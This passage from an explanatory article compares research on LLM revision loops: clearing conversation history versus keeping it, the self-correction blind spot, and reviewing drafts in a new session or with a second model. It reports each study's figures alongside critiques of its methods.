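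Without those runs, clearing the history led to more new drafts in seven of the nine rows. Jiang and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the results, and some of the groups are small. Still, it shows that when a run gets stuck at the first revision, a program needs to do more than clear the history. It also needs to change something else, such as the randomness setting or the wording of the feedback.

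### Better results with the history kept

*A-ProS* (Tabassum, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for programming competitions. GPT-4 or GPT-5 writes a program, and the website Codeforces tests it. If the program fails, a second model diagnoses the fault and the first model tries again, up to three times.

They compared this system on 47 problems with a stateless version that cleared the models' conversations before each revision. DeepSeek-R1 was the critic in both versions. The table shows the share of problems solved so far. The last column gives the share of failed revisions that received the same type of verdict as the previous attempt, such as a wrong answer or a program that ran too slowly.

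| Writer and history | First attempt | 1 revision | 2 revisions | 3 revisions | Same type of failure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5, history kept | 21.3% | 27.7% | 34.0% | 40.4% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5, history cleared | 21.3% | 23.4% | 27.7% | 29.8% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, history kept | 10.6% | 14.9% | 19.1% | 25.5% | 14.2% |
| GPT-4, history cleared | 10.6% | 12.8% | 14.9% | 17.0% | 40.8% |

The final gaps of 10.6 and 8.5 percentage points are only five problems for GPT-5 and four for GPT-4, and neither is statistically significant (*p* = 0.063 and 0.125). Tabassum and colleagues also count 16 problems that only one of the GPT-5 versions solved, which must be a mistake, because a gap of five requires an odd number. They treat the solve rates as descriptive in their detailed results but claim in their introduction that persistent context drives the improvement.

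The difference in repeated failures is much larger. GPT-5 repeated a failure in 11 of 93 failed revisions with the history and in 43 of 103 without it. But the measure is crude. Two unrelated bugs count as a repeat if both produce wrong answers. A program that stops giving wrong answers but becomes too slow counts as avoiding a repeat, even if it is no closer to a solution.

The low rate with history may partly reflect such switching. On a larger set of 200 problems, wrong answers made up 43% of GPT-5's failures with this critic. If successive verdicts were independent, about 19% of consecutive failures would be two wrong answers in a row. The rate for all types of failure together was only 11.8%, so the history may have led the model to try something different, which isn't always an improvement.

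### Whether the stateless version received the failed program

The paper doesn't make clear whether the writer in the stateless version still received its failed program. The standard revision prompt includes the previous program, the verdict, details of the failed test and the critic's advice. But the description of the stateless version mentions only the verdict and the advice.

The critic is told to outline a fix without rewriting the program. If the program was missing from the writer's context, the writer received advice such as "handle the last element separately" with nothing to apply it to. The experiment would then mostly measure the effect of losing the program.

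After one revision, only one attempt has failed, so the standard prompt already contains everything important in the history. Yet the version with history had solved 13 problems with GPT-5 and seven with GPT-4, while the stateless version had solved 11 and six. Those gaps are small enough to be chance, but a missing program would also explain them.

The reset also seems to have cleared the critic's conversation. A critic with its own history can avoid repeating advice that failed, so some of the benefit may have come from the critic's memory. Tabassum and colleagues attribute the whole difference to conversation history, but their experiment can't separate the effect of the writer's history from that of the critic's.

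### Why the two experiments may disagree

The results most likely differ because some feedback covered more of the faults in each round. Jiang and colleagues' checker listed every remaining fault, so the latest report was enough to correct the draft. A programming judge typically reports only one failed test at a time, so a writer without the history can reintroduce an earlier fault, as in the latest-draft loop above.

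One programming problem in the A-ProS paper shows how this can happen. GPT-4's first program gave a wrong answer on test 1, the second was too slow on test 6, the third gave a wrong answer on test 8, and the fourth passed. The third program had to be faster than the second without repeating the first one's mistake. With the history cleared, GPT-4 would have received only the latest failure.

The experiments also cleared the history at different times. Jiang and colleagues cleared it only after a model had repeated itself, when the history was most likely to do harm. Tabassum and colleagues cleared it before every revision, including in runs that were making progress. Both sets of results could therefore be right if history usually helps but hurts once a model is stuck.

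The models also differed in strength. Stronger models are less prone to contextual drag, so GPT-5 may have used the information in its old attempts while copying their mistakes less often than an 8-billion-parameter model would.

The effect of clearing the history may also depend on the task. Getting a text to exactly 250 words takes a small adjustment, and old drafts help little with that. But a slow program may need a different algorithm, and a record of rejected ones can keep the model from trying them again.

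No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. A useful experiment would clear the dialogue but keep a list of every failed test, which a script can build without a model. If the list worked as well as the full history, the benefit of the full history would come from the test results and not from the old programs.

### Errors a model misses in its own answer

Clearing the history changes what the writer receives, while reviewing in a new session addresses the problem that models are poor at finding their own mistakes. In the influential paper *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024), Jie Huang and colleagues found that models couldn't correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying could make the answers worse, as Song (2026) recounts in *Cross-Context Review*. Their work predates today's reasoning models.

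In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested whether models miss errors in their own output because they can't recognise them. In the simplest example, the question is 1 + 1 and the answer given is 3. The model points out the mistake when the wrong answer is in the user's message, but stops without correcting it when the same answer is inserted as the beginning of its own reply.

Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot and calculates it as

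1 − *a*(own) / *a*(user)

where *a*(own) is the share of problems the model gets right when the error is in its own reply, and *a*(user) is the share when the error is in the user's message. A result of 0 means that the source makes no difference, and 1 means that the model never recovers from an error in its own reply. Across 14 open models without reasoning, the average was 64.5%. For Claude Sonnet 4, it was 41.4%.

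The cause appears to be training data, which consists mostly of polished answers and rarely shows a writer noticing and correcting a mistake. When Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning, many of which included corrections, the blind spot shrank by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89% on average across the models, without any training. With "Wait" added, Qwen3-14B's accuracy with reasoning turned off rose from 11.7% to 86.8%, slightly above the 84.3% it reached with reasoning on.

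Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and a few did slightly better with errors in their own replies. The leading models of late 2026 are all reasoning models, so the 64.5% figure probably has little relevance to them.

Tests with inserted errors also overstate how much a change of source can help. When Tsui showed models their own mistakes that they had failed to correct, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%, perhaps because they did not know enough to recognise the rest.

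The experiment also differs from an ordinary review, in which the reviewer is explicitly asked to look for faults. In the version with the model's own error, nobody asks the model to check anything. Both versions use a very short conversation, so the test measures the effect of the error's position, not of a long history. If position is the main problem, a program could paste the draft into a user message instead of starting a new session.

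Jiang and colleagues found weak evidence of a similar effect in revision. Llama completed 75% of the tasks when revising its own failed drafts and 81% to 85% when revising other models' failed drafts. But the other three models showed no consistent difference, and no comparison between draft sources was significant after correction for multiple tests.

### Cross-Context Review

Song's method, Cross-Context Review, gives a new session only the finished work and a request to look for errors. To test it, Song had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 pieces of work (code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts), then planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed each piece three times under each of four conditions.

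The table compares the conditions. Precision is the share of reported problems that matched a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the review found. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high.

| What the reviewer received | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| New session, finished work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, first review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
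| New session, finished work and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Reviewing in a new session clearly beat a second review in the same session (*p* = 0.004), but did not clearly beat a single review in the original session (*p* = 0.26). The single review found slightly more of the errors but also raised more false alarms. The first version of the paper reported an advantage over all three alternatives, but that advantage came from the first run. The new session's F1 score was 37.2% in that run, and 25.0% and 23.7% in the next two.

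Song also withdrew one of the three single-review runs from the original session. In that run, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that created the result files, so they may not have come from a real review. With the run included, the new session would have appeared significantly better.

Language may also have affected the comparison. The work and the reviews in the original session were in Korean, but the reviews in new sessions were in English. The model may review better in English, but the scoring program matched keywords against Korean descriptions and may have scored the English reviews too low.

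The planted errors may not be a fair test of the method either. One argument for a new session is that the old one contains the model's reasons for its choices, which could lead the model to defend a mistake. The old session contains no such reasons for a planted error, so a new session might help more with errors the model made itself, but this experiment can't show whether it does.

Whether a new session is cheaper depends on whether the original conversation is still cached. Song estimates that a review takes about 5,000 tokens in a new session, compared with over 50,000 in the original conversation. At the Claude Opus 5.5 prices given earlier, rereading 50,000 tokens from the cache costs 1 cent, while sending 5,000 new ones costs 2 cents. If the cache has expired, the original conversation costs 20 cents or more.

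### Adding a different model

A reviewing model from another company may find different errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reused the same 30 pieces of work and added reviews by GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

One new-session review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two new-session reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But the mixed pair didn't find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4 did, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

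Even the mixed pair missed more than 40% of the errors, so a refinement loop that stops when a reviewer finds nothing wrong could leave several errors in the draft.

### What a reviewer loses without the original brief

In the Cross-Context Review experiment, reviewers in a new session did slightly worse with the original request than without it, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. In the later study, withholding the request raised the F1 scores of the two Gemini models by 2 to 3 points and barely changed GPT-5.4's. Song didn't test those differences for significance.

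These results don't show that a reviewer can do without the brief. Many of the planted errors were wrong facts, contradictions or bugs, which a reader can find without knowing what the user asked for. None of the five categories specifically covered breaking a user's rule. A reviewer without the brief can't detect a broken word limit or a forbidden customer name, as in the earlier example of an announcement for hospital managers.

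A reviewer without the brief can also object to something the user wanted. For example, it might criticize an announcement for lacking technical detail when the user asked for one written for managers. If the writer treats every comment as an instruction, the next draft moves away from the task.

The writer needs the brief too. Zhao, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Aegix Pulse*, tested this with their company's system for writing social media posts. For 48 tasks, DeepSeek-V3 revised a post in response to a user's request. In one version, it received only the post and the request. In the other, it also received the original brief, a brand profile and style examples.

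Another model scored how well each revision made the requested change while preserving everything else. The average was 4.75 out of 5 with the extra material and 4.46 without it, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Scores for making the requested change were also slightly higher with the extra material (4.79 against 4.50), perhaps because a request such as "make it warmer" is easier to interpret with information about the audience and the brand. Human reviewers of 24 tasks saw a smaller difference in the same direction, but they often disagreed with each other.

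The experiment covered only one revision, so it shows little about the effect over many revisions. Javaji and colleagues' 12-round experiment, in which the prompts left out the original task, suggests that small losses can add up.

A brief can become outdated if the user changes the task. In Aegix Pulse, a request to change the tone or title leads to an ordinary revision with the same brief, while a request to change the audience or topic leads to a new brief once the user confirms it. This prevents a writer from receiving a brief for hospital managers together with feedback meant for a patient leaflet.

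A reviewer in a new session can still receive written rules. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) describes Kleene, a code review system at the company GA technologies. Kleene starts three kinds of reviewers, none of which receives the earlier conversation. The first works from the code alone, the second also consults outside sources, and the third checks the code against the project's rules. To keep its input short, the rule checker first receives a brief description of when each rule applies, then opens only those it selects as relevant.

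The two-step review suggested earlier for a coder's reasoning would also work for the brief. The reviewer would first look for errors with access to only the draft, then receive the user's original message and check the draft against each requirement.
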